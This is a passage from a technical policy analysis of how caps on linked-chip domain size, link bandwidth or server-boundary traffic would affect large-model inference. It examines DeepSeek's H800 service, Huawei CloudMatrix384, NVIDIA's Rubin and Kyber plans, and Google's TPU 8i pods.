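Under the same data limit, sending the cache to whichever pod receives the request is slower than recomputing it. Even with the smallest cache, at 890 bytes per token, the connection can deliver the cache for about 140,000 tokens per second, while Lucid's rack can recompute 450,000. Recomputing does use GPU time, however.

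Developers can also reduce the total by changing how agents work. An agent that combined two steps into one request would need 25 turns of 8,000 tokens, and the total would fall to 2.6 million. If it replaced older text with a summary and kept its context below 40,000 tokens, the total for the original 50 turns would be about 1.8 million. However, combining steps means that the model receives results less often, and a summary can leave out something the agent needs later.

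Reducing the compute needed for prefill saves time but doesn't change the ratio. In V4.1-Flash, the upper half of the layers builds its long-range cache from the output of the lower half, so nearly all prompt tokens can skip the upper half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. By Lucid's formula, a GB200 rack running this model could process all 5.1 million tokens in about a quarter of a second, compared with 11 seconds for the 6-trillion-parameter model. An operator might accept the processing time for a small model but not for a large one.

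Neither Scher and Thiergart's boundary limit nor the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested includes a random router, so under either limit an operator could send each request back to the pod that holds the conversation's cache. Long contexts would then add no further penalty for agents, as long as the pod had enough storage.

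## Whether software and model design can replace missing links

If a model is too big for one group of the permitted size, an operator can spread it over several groups and write software that compensates for the slower scale-out network between them. DeepSeek did this commercially on servers with H800s, the GPUs whose links NVIDIA had slowed to comply with the 2022 US export rule.

### DeepSeek's service on eight-GPU servers

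An H800 server has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, too little in total to hold DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes of weights. Each GPU can send 200 gigabytes per second to other GPUs in the server over NVLink, and 50 gigabytes per second to other servers over its own InfiniBand connection. Zhao and colleagues write that the rates in practice are about 160 and 40 gigabytes per second.

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of servers. In the deployment that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, a prefill group had four servers, or 32 GPUs. In each layer, every GPU held eight of the 256 experts and a copy of a busy one. Without the copies, the other GPUs would have had to wait for the one holding a busy expert. DeepSeek measured the load and changed which experts were copied about every ten minutes.

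DeepSeek's decode group had 40 servers, or 320 GPUs, and each GPU held only one expert per layer, which saves reading time in the same way as the wide expert groups on the GB200 rack. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also concludes that output per server rises as the experts spread over more servers. DeepSeek later managed with less than half as many servers. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the later group had 18 servers with 144 GPUs, and each GPU held two of the experts the router chooses among and a copy of the expert all tokens share.

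DeepSeek also designed the model around the slow network. A token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, which would mean sending its data over InfiniBand eight times. The router therefore has to choose experts on at most four servers. Each of those servers receives one copy of the token's data and passes it on over NVLink. This helps most in training, where DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers. A prefill group has only four servers anyway, and in decode the GPUs send data straight to one another over InfiniBand.

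To hide the remaining delay, the software alternates between two half-batches, as DeepSeek's speed estimate assumes. The technical report describes this method for prefill. DeepSeek was still exploring it for decode at the time, but the later service included it.

The traffic is large but within the network's capacity. A GPU that produces 1,850 tokens per second, the average DeepSeek reported, sends roughly this much data:

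1,850 tokens × 58 expert layers × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes = 18.5 GB per second

The three bytes cover sending each number to an expert and returning the result. At 18.5 gigabytes per second, the GPU uses a little under half of the bandwidth its InfiniBand connection achieves in practice.

### What the service achieved, and at what speed

The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* summarises figures that DeepSeek published in early 2025 for one day of its service. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from caches, and generated 168 billion output tokens. The service ran on an average of 227 servers, which would have cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. If DeepSeek had sold every token at R1's prices, its revenue would have been $562,027 and its profit 545 per cent of the cost.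 Its actual revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1, most of the use was free and prices fell at night.

DeepSeek's margin is now out of date, but its throughput is still good evidence that a large model can run cheaply in domains of eight GPUs. However, each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, close to the speed at which SemiAnalysis later found no difference in cost between eight-GPU servers and a 72-GPU rack. DeepSeek's figures therefore don't show how well the method works for customers who want faster answers.

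Others could soon do the same. In May 2025, LMSYS Org's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* reported 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 12 H100 servers. It put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's own price.

SemiAnalysis has tested R1 at a higher speed, 50 tokens per second for each user, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. A million tokens cost $4.38 on the H100 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*) and $0.34 on the H200 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*). The H200 has the same links and arithmetic units as the H100 but more memory. A server with eight H200s can hold the model at eight bits per weight, but one with eight H100s can't, so the model has to run across servers. On the newer B300, which also fits the model in one server, the cost is $0.35 (*Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*).

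The network alone probably doesn't explain the thirteenfold difference between H100 and H200. The H200 also reads its memory faster and has more space for KV caches. The H100 software may have been poorly tuned, because its highest throughput in these tests, 1,376 tokens per second per GPU, is about a quarter of what LMSYS's rates would give for the same mix of input and output. Still, the gap between the two chips is only about twofold at their highest throughput, where users wait longest. Spreading a model over the scale-out network seems to reduce throughput only a little when each user is served slowly, but a great deal at higher speeds.

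### Attention and experts on separate machines

DeepSeek's GPUs each do two jobs, attention for their own users and expert work for everyone. Some operators give these jobs to different machines. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Infer*, explain the reason with the A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second and read 2 terabytes. At two bytes per weight, it needs about 156 tokens in a batch to keep its arithmetic units busy:

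312 trillion operations per second ÷ 2 trillion bytes per second = 156

In a model that sends each token to two of eight experts, a batch of 156 tokens gives each expert 39, so the expert's GPUs run at a quarter of their capacity at best. In DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to eight of 256 experts, the same batch would give each expert about five.

A larger batch would help, but the caches for its users don't fit in memory. MegaScale-Infer, a system from researchers at ByteDance and Peking University, therefore runs many copies of the attention part, each with its own users and caches. The copies all send tokens to one shared set of expert machines, which get large batches without storing any caches. Operators can also buy different chips for the two jobs, with plenty of memory for attention and low-cost compute for the experts.

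Each token has to cross the network twice in every expert layer. To keep the machines busy meanwhile, the system divides the batch into smaller ones that go back and forth between the two sides. If both sides take equally long to compute, the number of small batches has to be at least:

2 × (1 + transfer time ÷ computing time)

When a transfer takes half as long as the computation, three small batches are enough. If it takes longer than the computation, adding batches doesn't help, because the network can't carry data as fast as the chips produce it.

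On models with 132 to 317 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues measured up to 1.9 times the decode throughput per GPU of other serving systems. With a mixture of GPU types, they report 1.7 times the throughput per dollar in one part of the paper and 1.86 times in another. To achieve these results, they had to write their own communication library, which carried 4.2 times as much data as NVIDIA's standard library with 68 per cent less delay.

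These gains are measured against other software, so they don't show how the system would compare with a larger domain. The design also suits models with a few large experts. Each expert machine normally stores one expert, so a model with 256 experts per layer would need at least 256 GPUs for the experts alone.

StepFun, another Chinese developer, built its Step-3 model and serving system together around the same separation. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes this as possibly one of the first production-quality systems to use that separation. NVIDIA divides the work the same way between GPUs and Groq's LPUs, and connects the two with Ethernet.

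### More linked chips instead of cleverer software

Huawei took the opposite approach with CloudMatrix384. Its Ascend 910 chips are weaker than NVIDIA's, so it links many more of them. The system fills 16 racks, four of which contain only switches. Zuo and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, report that a chip loses less than 3 per cent of its bandwidth when it communicates with another server instead of within its own, and that the delay grows by less than a microsecond.

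They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips. Each Ascend package contains two dies, and the software treats each die as a separate device. For decode, 160 packages provided 320 dies, with one expert per layer on each. Of these, 256 held the different experts that the router chooses among, 32 held extra copies of busy ones and 32 held copies of the shared expert. The other 96 packages formed six prefill groups of 16. The following results are for decode with about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens of context:

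| System | Chips in one domain | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, H800 | 8 | 1,850 | about 20 |
| DeepSeek's published test, H800 | 8 | 2,325 | 20 |
| LMSYS's software, H100 | 8 | 2,172 | 18 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 1,943 | 20 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 974 | 41 |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 538 | 67 |

At about 20 tokens per second, the Huawei chips perform roughly as well as H800s in domains of eight. Zuo and colleagues emphasise that the Ascend produces more tokens per trillion operations, 1.29 against 0.93 for DeepSeek's service. That comparison makes the Ascend look better than it is, because decode depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic.

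The fastest result also doesn't prove that Huawei's links allowed a speed that InfiniBand couldn't reach. It equals the 67 tokens per second that Zhao and colleagues calculated as the ceiling for InfiniBand, but Huawei's software guesses an additional token at each step, and the test assumes that 70 per cent of the guesses are right. Each step therefore yields 1.7 tokens on average and can take 25 milliseconds at that speed, compared with just under 15 in DeepSeek's calculation.

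The small gain from hiding communication is a better sign of what the links contribute. Hiding it by splitting the batch in two raised Huawei's decode throughput by 6 to 9 per cent, while Zuo and colleagues cite a gain of 35 per cent for H100 clusters. On the H100 clusters' slower network, software recovers much of the time that faster links would have saved.

Fast links also speed up the reuse of stored conversations. Huawei keeps old KV caches in the CPU memory of all the servers, where any AI chip can fetch them. Prefill throughput was up to 1.52 times as high when the chips fetched caches over the fast links instead of the ordinary data-centre network.

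A cap of 72 packages would forbid the 160-package decode group, but it would still allow 144 dies. At two experts per die, these could hold the 256 experts and 32 spare copies, as DeepSeek's 144 GPUs do. A cap of eight packages would force Huawei to send expert traffic over its scale-out network, which would remove the advantage it built the system for.

Chips that keep all of a model's weights in on-chip memory are much more vulnerable to a cap on cluster size. Seventy-two of Groq's LPUs hold 36 gigabytes, while DeepSeek-V3 needs about 340 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, which would take about 680 LPUs. An operator could connect groups of 72 over Ethernet, but each crossing between groups would add delay, which matters because customers buy these chips for their speed.

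### What each kind of limit leaves in place

Nearly all of these methods move traffic from fast links to the scale-out network. They work under a size limit because the scale-out network is still available. They also work under a link limit if that limit is high enough, as the H800 shows.

A strict limit on data crossing each server's boundary blocks these software and model-design workarounds. At 18.5 gigabytes per second per GPU, one of DeepSeek's decode servers sends about 140 gigabytes per second to the other 17. Lucid Computing's limit of 125 megabytes per second is about 1,100 times lower and would cut the server's output from 14,800 tokens per second to about 13. Under the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested, the server would produce one token every nine or ten seconds. Overlapping communication with computation can't help when a transfer takes a thousand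 times as long as the computation.

| Remedy | Size limit of eight chips | Link limit | Boundary limit around each server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts spread over several servers | Works, best at low speeds | Works if the limit exceeds the traffic | Fails |
| Each token restricted to a few servers | Works | Works | Fails, because too much traffic remains |
| Communication overlapped with computation | Works | Works until transfers take longer than computing | Fails |
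| Attention and experts on separate machines | Works | Works, with more small batches | Fails |
| More linked chips, as in CloudMatrix384 | Forbidden | Loses much of its benefit | Fails |
| Weights in on-chip memory | Far too few chips | Slower | Fails for large models |
| Several tokens predicted per step | Works | Works | Works |
| Fewer bits per weight, or a smaller model | Works | Works | Works |

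The last column changes if inspectors draw the boundary around the whole group of servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that a model may need dozens or low hundreds of closely connected chips, and their estimate for R1 uses a node of 72. DeepSeek's H800 service would need a bigger pod. Its throughput figures imply that prefill took about 42 per cent of GPU time, so a decode group of 144 GPUs needs three or four prefill groups of 32. The prefill groups have to pass their caches to the decode group, so all 240 to 272 GPUs belong in one pod. Operators with older or weaker chips would need permission for pods with several times as many chips as a GB200 rack.

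If the scale-up domain stays limited to one server, the operator has to fit the model inside that server. DeepSeek could have served a four-bit copy of R1 from a single H800 server, but this might have reduced accuracy and would have left much less memory for users' requests than a group of servers has.

Models can also still predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek-V3 has a small additional module that predicts the token after next, and the main model checks the prediction during its next step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of these predictions are correct, which makes output 1.8 times as fast but slightly reduces throughput. Because the model needs fewer steps, each user waits for fewer exchanges.

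### What the remedies cost

Working around a slow network in software can take up processing power or memory. During training, DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent of the chip, to communication. For inference, DeepSeek avoided this by letting the network adapters move the data. Spare copies of experts take up memory. In the 320-GPU decode group, 64 GPUs held only these copies and the shared expert.

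Compression also has limits. DeepSeek halved the data going to the experts by sending one byte per number instead of two. It also developed a more accurate compact format, but converting numbers to and from it would have increased the work of each exchange by 50 to 100 per cent, so the company abandoned it.

Much of the engineering is reusable. DeepSeek published its communication library, and LMSYS came close to matching the company's throughput within about ten weeks of the figures being published. But new models can require new work. DeepSeek-V4 has three kinds of cache and two stores for partly compressed data, and LMSYS Org (2026) had to design a new index to keep all five consistent. SemiAnalysis reports that V4 ran badly on AMD's chips at release, and that engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by day 26. Every operator faces such problems, with or without a cap, but one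 who also has to hide the delays of a slow network has more to rewrite for each new model.

The restriction on which experts a token can reach is harder to add later, because DeepSeek trained its model with it. A company that expected a size limit could plan for it in its next model, but one with a finished model would have to rely on the other methods.

How well the remedies work over time depends on whether the scale-out network keeps up with the chips. By the figures NVIDIA first gave for Rubin, each GPU has about four times the scale-out bandwidth and NVLink bandwidth of an H100, and about 6.6 times the memory bandwidth. The scale-out network has kept pace with NVLink, though both have fallen behind memory. On these figures, an operator under a size limit is not clearly worse off than before.

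A fixed link limit would become tighter as GPUs got faster. LMSYS measured 13,386 output tokens per second per GPU on the GB200 rack. At that rate, each GPU would send about 134 gigabytes per second in DeepSeek's data formats, seven times as much as an H800 sent in DeepSeek's service. The H800's NVLink could have carried nearly 11 times the traffic of DeepSeek's GPUs, but only 1.5 times the traffic of a GB200 GPU.

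## What vendors deliver and what buyers use for inference

Operators can't yet buy most of the larger domains on NVIDIA's roadmap. The Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's newest system in production, links 72 GPUs, the same number as the rack NVIDIA announced in March 2024. Cloud companies spend heavily on inference and want to reduce that cost, so the systems they accept, reject and keep renting are some evidence of how many linked chips they need.

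### The July 2026 report on Kyber

In early July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported on X that NVIDIA would not ship the Kyber NVL144, its planned 144-GPU rack, until 2028, more than 12 months late. The firm blamed the midplane, the circuit board that replaces the rack's cables. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites trade analyses that describe a board of nearly a square metre, laminated from three sections of 26 layers each. Its copper lines are at most 25 micrometres apart. NVIDIA can't easily go back to cables, because Kyber would need more than 20,000 of them, four times as many as the Vera Rubin rack. The design had already changed once, from 72 compute blades in the 2025 prototype Lockwood describes to 36 boards in the 2026 version.

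NVIDIA also had a fallback called NVL72x2, which would have placed two of its current racks back to back and linked all 144 GPUs with copper. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA cancelled it after its largest customers objected to running two cabinets as one unit. The Decoder adds that they disliked the unusual layout and the extra work of operating it.

SemiAnalysis expects the eight-rack NVL576 to be delayed as well, or to ship only in small numbers, because it depends on optical switches that won't be ready for full production before the Feynman generation. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying this leaves NVIDIA with no "proven solution to expand the scale-up world size for Rubin Ultra". If so, the largest Rubin Ultra domain in 2027 would have 72 GPUs, like today's.

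NVL72x2 would have doubled the domain without waiting for the midplane or for optics, but customers objected to its awkward cabinet. Their objection suggests that they didn't expect twice as many linked GPUs to make tokens much cheaper, since that would have been a good reason to accept the cabinet. But they may have expected Kyber to give them the same domain in a better form, and they presumably had training in mind as well as inference.

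The reported reduction from four dies to two in each Rubin Ultra package also matters for a cap. Reaching 288 dies would take 144 packages instead of 72. If negotiators had set a limit of 72 packages based on NVIDIA's 2025 plan, it would therefore allow only half the computing power they had expected for 2027.

The Decoder reports that NVIDIA plans to make up for the missing systems by selling more of its current racks. These are a reasonable substitute for inference as long as the model fits in 72 GPUs, which every open-weight model now does.

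### What NVIDIA has said since

NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware on 6 July that its "roadmap is intact" but gave no details. Tom's Hardware points out that this could have meant the original plan or one already revised. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the rumour and that suppliers in Taiwan did not expect a Kyber delay to change the company's chip roadmap. A week later Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin hardware but, according to Shilov, did not address Kyber.

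Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026. His interim successor, Colette Kress, said with the next quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, gives the schedule as Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. NVIDIA could keep to these chip dates by putting Rubin Ultra GPUs into the current 72-GPU rack, so Kress's statement is compatible with all of SemiAnalysis's account.

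Still, the press reports of a Kyber delay all trace back to SemiAnalysis, whose reports of cancellations are not always right. When packaging capacity for Blackwell chips ran short, SemiAnalysis wrote that the eight-GPU versions were "effectively now being cancelled" apart from some low initial volumes. NVIDIA went on to sell eight-GPU B200 servers, which SemiAnalysis now uses in its own benchmarks. Kyber's date could change again, to earlier or later.

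If the forecast is right, a cap of 72 packages would deny NVIDIA's customers little beyond a few early or experimental systems before 2028. The forecast does not cover other vendors.

### What NVIDIA's customers run

The 72-GPU rack is selling fast. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, and its racks are running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Kerravala writes that the largest cloud companies put them into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the first Blackwell racks. These figures show that buyers want the system, but not how much of the demand is for inference rather than training, or how much comes from linking 72 GPUs rather than from having a faster GPU.

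Buyers also still use older, smaller domains. Kress said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper GPUs, which normally come in eight-GPU servers, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. The high prices probably reflect a general shortage of computing power, and some of those GPUs may be training models. Even so, customers who agree to these rates must still find eight-GPU servers useful.

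Kress also said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. NVIDIA's standard domain stayed at 72 GPUs throughout, so a larger domain can't explain the fall. Better software, newer chips and competition between model companies are more plausible causes.

NVIDIA continues to offer eight-GPU servers with its newest chips. Oracle plans to rent out a version with Rubin GPUs for training, fine-tuning and inference, according to the announcement Investing News Network carried. Part of its appeal is unrelated to domain size, since it uses Intel processors and customers can keep software written for them. The 72-GPU rack uses NVIDIA's own Vera processors.

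The server's network would slow down a very large model spread over many such machines. It carries 6.4 terabits per second for eight GPUs, or 100 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Even a GB200 GPU would send 134 gigabytes of expert traffic per second at LMSYS's decode rate. The server is better suited to models that fit in its own 2.3 terabytes of memory, or to users who accept slower answers.

### Eight-chip groups for reading prompts

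NVIDIA also plans to rely on small domains for prefill. In 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, but left it out of its March 2026 conference. Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* that the chip might return with Feynman. According to Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026), the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said in September that it would arrive in early 2027, in its own rack and with HBM4 memory instead of GDDR7.

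Kuo describes a CPX rack of 64 to 256 chips in which NVLink connects only the eight chips on each tray and Ethernet connects the trays. Each CPX has 1 to 1.5 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, less than half the figure NVIDIA first announced for Rubin. NVIDIA recommends one CPX for every Rubin GPU. The CPX chips process the prompts and send the KV caches over Ethernet to a Vera Rubin NVL72, which generates the answers.

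If NVIDIA builds this, half the accelerators in one of its main inference systems will be in domains of eight. A size limit of eight would allow the prefill half unchanged but ban the decode half. Under a boundary limit, the CPX chips and the Rubin rack would have to share a pod of about 144 packages, even though no NVLink domain in the pod would exceed 72. The details come from a single analyst, and NVIDIA has already changed its plans for this chip at least once.

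### Google's pods for training and inference

Google offers domains with thousands of chips, but mainly for training. Its Ironwood TPU came in two pod sizes, and The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) called the 256-chip pod "suitable for inference" and the 9,216-chip pod suitable for training. In April 2026, Google announced separate chips for the two jobs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving models (Gupta and Mugazambi, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, 2026).

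| Pod | Main use | Chips | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, small | Inference | 256 | 49 TB |
| Ironwood, large | Training | 9,216 | 1,770 TB |
| TPU 8i | Inference | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active | 332 TB, of which 295 active |
| TPU 8t | Training | 9,600 | about 2,070 TB |

The 8i pod has about an eighth as many chips as the 8t pod, although Google can clearly build larger ones. But it has 4.5 times as many chips as the small Ironwood pod from a year earlier, or four times as many counting only active chips, and nearly seven times as much total memory. If negotiators in 2025 had chosen 256 chips as a generous limit for inference, Google's next inference pod would have far exceeded it.

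That growth depends partly on which chips are labeled as inference hardware. Google promoted Ironwood as an inference chip, and The Next Platform supposed that a very large inference job could use the bigger Ironwood pod, which has 9,216 chips. If that pod is the baseline, the largest domain on Google's inference hardware has shrunk to an eighth of that size.

The 8i pod's size may be partly meant for training, too. Gupta and Mugazambi also recommend the chip for post-training, the later stages of training, in which a model often learns from large numbers of its own answers. Generating those answers is the same work as inference, but a treaty that restricted training would not need to allow for it.

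A cap would need a rule on whether to count installed or active chips. Google doesn't explain why the pod has 128 more installed chips than active ones, but the extra chips are presumably spares that replace failed ones. A limit of 1,024 chips would allow the pod only if inspectors counted active chips. They would then have to make sure that the operator never switched on the rest.

### How the TPU 8i links its chips

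Google's training pods use a three-dimensional torus. Each chip connects only to its nearest neighbours in a grid, and the ends of every row join up to form a ring. Data for a distant chip have to pass through others on the way, and each step from one chip to the next is a hop. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest trip covers half of each ring:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

That is acceptable for training methods that send most data to neighbouring chips, but expert traffic can go to any chip in the group, and the whole group waits for the slowest delivery.

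The 8i replaces the torus with a network called Boardfly. Each board holds four chips, and copper links connect it to the other seven boards in its 32-chip group. Optical switches connect 36 groups. Each board has 16 outside links and uses 11 within the group. The remaining five per board give each group 40 links, enough for a direct connection to each of the other 35 groups.

Data cross at most seven hops between any two chips. If all chips on a board are one hop apart, the data need up to three hops to reach the chip with the right optical link, one to cross to the other group, and up to three more to reach the destination chip. Google says the shorter routes cut delays by up to 50 per cent for communication-heavy work.

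Boardfly's reduction from 16 hops to seven is relative to a torus of 1,024 chips, a size Ironwood pods don't come in. By the same arithmetic, a 256-chip torus would need at most 16 hops if arranged 16 by 16, or 10 if arranged 4 by 8 by 8. The 8i can therefore link four times as many active chips as the small Ironwood pod while keeping its longest route shorter, which avoids some of the delay that a larger domain usually adds.

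### What the 80 per cent includes

Google claims that the 8i delivers up to 80 per cent more performance per dollar than Ironwood, particularly for large mixture-of-experts models served at low latency. Gupta and Mugazambi don't say which Ironwood pod they used for the comparison, or how many chips of either kind ran the model.

Much else changed between the two chips. The 8i has 50 per cent more memory than Ironwood and three times as much fast memory on the chip. Its memory bandwidth is about 17 per cent higher, based on the percentages in Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. A new unit on the chip combines partial results up to five times as fast. SemiAnalysis' glossary entry *Boardfly* adds that the links carry twice as much data and that the 8i can calculate with four-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't. A cap on pod size would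 leave all of these improvements in place. The 80 per cent also depends on what Google charges.

Google's figures therefore don't show whether 1,152 linked chips serve a model better than several groups of 256. The formula for decode speed gives a rough idea of when they might. The following upper limits for one user assume a fixed delay of 1 millisecond per token and leave out the KV cache:

| Group | Model with 1 TB of weights | Model with 6 TB of weights |
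|---|---|---|
| 72 TPU 8i | 382 tokens/s | 94 tokens/s |
| 256 TPU 8i | 688 tokens/s | 268 tokens/s |
| 1,024 TPU 8i | 898 tokens/s | 595 tokens/s |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 580 tokens/s | 187 tokens/s |

Quadrupling the number of chips from 256 to 1,024 raises the smaller model's speed by less than a third but more than doubles the larger model's. A 256-chip cap would mainly affect customers who want very fast answers from very large models.

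Memory is not a reason to link so many chips. At one byte per parameter, a 6-trillion-parameter model would fill half the memory of 42 TPU 8i chips, so one pod could hold more than 20 copies, each with as much memory for caches as for parameters. An operator might well divide the pod into many separate services, although Gupta and Mugazambi don't give the slice sizes that customers can rent.

### The same cap on two vendors' chips

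A limit of 72 packages would restrict Google's customers more than NVIDIA's. Seventy-two TPU 8i chips have as much memory as a Vera Rubin rack, but only about 45 per cent of its memory bandwidth and a fifth of its peak four-bit computing power. Google needs about 160 chips to match the rack's memory bandwidth and more than 350 to match its computing power.

Two systems of equal size show the difference. Supermicro sells a configuration with 1,152 Rubin GPUs and 331 terabytes of memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks*. A full 8i pod from Google has the same number of chips and almost the same amount of memory. Supermicro's system has 16 racks of 72 GPUs, so it would already satisfy a size limit of 72 chips. Google's pod is a single domain, which the operator would have to split into at least 16 parts to meet the limit.

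The Tom's Hardware article on the eighth-generation TPU reports that Anthropic has committed to 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, Meta has a large rental agreement, and Apple uses TPUs to answer Siri requests. The article doesn't say which pods these companies will use, and they may care more about price than about linking a thousand chips. Price was Ironwood's advantage in SemiAnalysis's tests.

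SemiAnalysis expects the 8i to be competitive with the Vera Rubin NVL72 but has not yet published a test of it. If the two turn out about equal, Google's large domain mostly makes up for slower chips, as Huawei's does, and customers under a 72-package cap could switch to NVIDIA's rack without losing much. Google Cloud already rents both. If the 8i proves clearly cheaper or faster on the largest models but loses that advantage in the same test on a 72-chip slice, the cap would be a real handicap well before Kyber arrives.
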